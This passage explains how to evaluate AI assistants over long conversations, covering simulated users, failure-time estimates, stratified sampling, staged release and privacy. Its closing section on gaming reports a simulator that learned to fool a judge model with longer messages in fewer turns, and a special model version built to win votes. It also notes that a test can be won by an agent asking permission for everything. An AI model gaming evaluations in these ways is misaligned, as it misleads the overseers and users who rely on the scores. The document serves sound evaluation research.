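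Automatic checks of the result can also be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so the check may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with it. But the check could also reject a valid alternative solution, so it makes sense to report both its result and the customers' judgment.

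A grader who reads replies one at a time will also miss what a model never does. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions, and in some runs the user had a mental-health crisis halfway through.

After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in comparable stretches without one, mostly because it recommended steps too early. It also often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up. Reviewers who didn't know which messages were simulated found the simulated and real messages about equally consistent with the personas (87.9% and 88.0%). That doesn't show that the 22 people would have reacted to a crisis as the simulations did.

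### What to report

Wu and colleagues' UserSWE results are a good example to follow because they give the share of tasks solved within one, two, four and eight turns, so a buyer can look at the length closest to their own use. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied length separately from the task in *Towards Natural Personalization* by adding unrelated conversations to the histories of invented users, which made histories of about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Models followed the users' preferences less well as the histories grew.

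For safety, it helps to report how long a conversation usually lasts before the first serious failure. Conversations end at different points, so an evaluator can't simply divide failures by conversations. Let $n_i$ be the number that reach turn $i$ without a serious failure, and $d_i$ the number that have their first one at that turn. The estimated chance of getting through $t$ turns is

$$\hat G(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

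Suppose that, out of 100 conversations, 10 fail at turn 3, 50 end safely after turn 5, and 10 of the remaining 40 fail at turn 20. Only 20% of the conversations failed, but the chance of getting through 20 turns without a failure is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the risk for a conversation that long is 32.5%. This method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, assumes that the conversations that ended early would have been as risky as the others if they had continued. If people leave because they expect a failure, the estimate will be too low.

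Besides the mean, evaluators should report a figure that reflects bad runs, such as the share of tasks that an agent completes in five out of five attempts.

Evaluations should report the simulator's mistakes separately. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes an audit that classifies each conversation as valid, invalid or uncertain and keeps that verdict separate from the assistant's score. Discarding invalid conversations could inflate the score of an assistant whose confusing replies cause the simulator's mistakes.

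If a test counts only serious failures, an agent can do well by asking permission for everything. Suppose a guess has probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess costs $L$ extra turns, and a question costs $c$ turns. Asking saves the user time when

$$pL > c$$

If a wrong guess wastes three turns and a question takes one, an agent should ask when the chance of guessing wrong is 40%, because guessing would waste an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 turns. It shouldn't ask when the chance is 10%, because the average falls to 0.3. When an action is hard to undo, the loss from a wrong guess, $L$, is much larger, so the agent should ask even if it has only a small doubt.

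Evaluators can mix vague requests with clear ones and report how often the agent asks questions about each kind. Questions about clear requests are mostly unnecessary. Evaluators can also ask people how burdensome the questions were. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the number of questions and the effort of answering them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Long, high-stakes sessions are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 90% of sessions have 2 turns and 10% have 50. An evaluator can run 20,000 turns in total and separates ordinary sessions from high-stakes ones, such as those about medicines or deleting files. A sample in proportion to real use would have about 2,941 sessions, and only 15 of them would be both long and high-stakes.

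A better plan takes more of the rare sessions and fewer of the common ones.

| Group | Share of real sessions | Proportional sample | Planned sample | Turns used by the plan | Serious failures in the planned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | 88% | 2,588 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Short, high-stakes | 2% | 59 | 250 | 500 | 10 (4%) |
| Long, ordinary | 9.5% | 279 | 230 | 11,500 | 23 (10%) |
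| Long, high-stakes | 0.5% | 15 | 120 | 6,000 | 36 (30%) |

The plan has slightly fewer long, ordinary sessions than the proportional sample, but they make up a larger share of its 1,600 sessions (14%).

The planned sample contains 79 failures in 1,600 sessions, or 4.9%. That figure is too high for real use, because the plan deliberately included more risky sessions. To correct it, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate $\hat p_h$ by its real share $W_h$:

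$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.88(0.01) + 0.02(0.04) + 0.095(0.10) + 0.005(0.30) = 2.1\%$$

The uncertainty of the result is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of sessions tested in each group. This standard error is 0.34 percentage points for the plan and would be 0.25 for the proportional sample. In exchange for that small loss, the standard error for long, high-stakes sessions falls from about 12 points to about 4.

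The reason to oversample long sessions is to learn what happens in them. An evaluator who wanted only the overall rate would undersample them, because each one costs 25 times as much as a short one. The most efficient sample sizes for estimating that rate are proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)/c_h}$, where $c_h$ is the cost of a session. Only about 6% of the sample would then be long sessions, a smaller share than in real use.

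An evaluator can use the same results to answer other questions by changing the weights. If use is measured in turns instead of sessions, long sessions account for 74% of it, and a randomly chosen turn has an 8.4% chance of coming from a session with a serious failure. The shares need regular updates from real usage, since the mix of tasks can change within months.

Evaluators can also adjust the plan as results arrive. When Showdown compares models, it favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If a pair has $N$ votes and its results have variance $\Sigma$, its priority is proportional to

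$$\sqrt{\Sigma/N} - \sqrt{\Sigma/(N+1)}$$

If two pairs have equal variance, one with 25 votes has nearly eight times the priority of one with 100. An evaluator could use the same rule to choose which group of sessions to test next.

### Staged release and follow-up

A simulated user can't lose a job or regret a decision a year later, so some effects will appear only after release. A developer can limit any harm by releasing a new model to a small group first, then expanding access only if the results meet conditions set in advance.

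Small groups can rule out only common failures. If none of $n$ typical users experiences a serious failure, the upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 users, that limit is 0.3%, which could mean 2.1 million people in a product with 700 million weekly users. A second stage with 100,000 users and no failures would lower the limit to 21,000 people.

Each stage also has to last long enough. A thousand people using a model for 30 days and 30,000 people using it for one day both produce 30,000 user-days, but only the longer trial can reveal growing dependence or code that breaks in the third week. Keeping a random group on the old model helps separate the new model's effects from those of repeated use or outside events.

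Developers can ask users for permission to contact them later, then ask whether the code still runs, whether they followed the advice, and how they rate it in hindsight. Established questionnaires are better for measuring well-being. Mitchell and colleagues warn that programs inferring a person's psychological state from their messages give only weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully.

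People who don't reply may differ from those who do. If 60% of users reply and 10% of them report harm, the true rate among all users could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Reporting that range is more honest than assuming those who didn't reply had the same experience, and a wide range is a reason to spend more on reaching them.

### Cost, noise, privacy and gaming

Long tests cost more, but the cost per usable conversation matters more than the cost per conversation. If each simulated conversation costs £1, a usable one costs about £7.10 when 14.1% of the simulator's conversations are valid, and about £2.20 when 46.2% are. Evaluators can use a few full-length runs to find the shortest test that leads to the same decision. In SPINE, for example, five turns were enough to rank the four commercial models.

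Long tests are also noisy, though running all the models on the same tasks removes some of the noise. It also matters how an evaluator divides a fixed number of runs. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. If both are 0.1, running 400 tasks once gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while running 100 tasks four times gives 3.5. Most tasks therefore need only one run, with repeats on a smaller set to measure the worst ones.

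Privacy is harder to protect in long records, because months of chats can identify someone even without a name. Min and colleagues obtained consent from the people who donated their histories, removed identifying details and tested crisis scenarios only on simulated users. Huang plans to release conversation identifiers and labels without the text. To measure many delayed outcomes, a developer needs only the user's answer to a question, not the transcript. But the user's consent doesn't cover the friends and relatives that chats often mention.

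Developers can also learn to do well on a long test without serving users better. Gul and colleagues saw how quickly this can happen when they trained a simulator against a fixed program that judged whether the simulator sounded human. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was getting the highest marks by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. To counter this, they retrained the judge every 25 steps.

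For agents, evaluators can reserve some user simulators for testing and keep them out of training. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained with their simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when other models played the user in the test. Scale AI keeps the votes behind its rankings private and lists only publicly available models, so a developer can't do what Meta did with Maverick and enter a special version built for voters. These measures make gaming harder, but developers can still adapt to whatever the published scores reward. Following up with real users can help check for this, as long as developers don't train on the answers.
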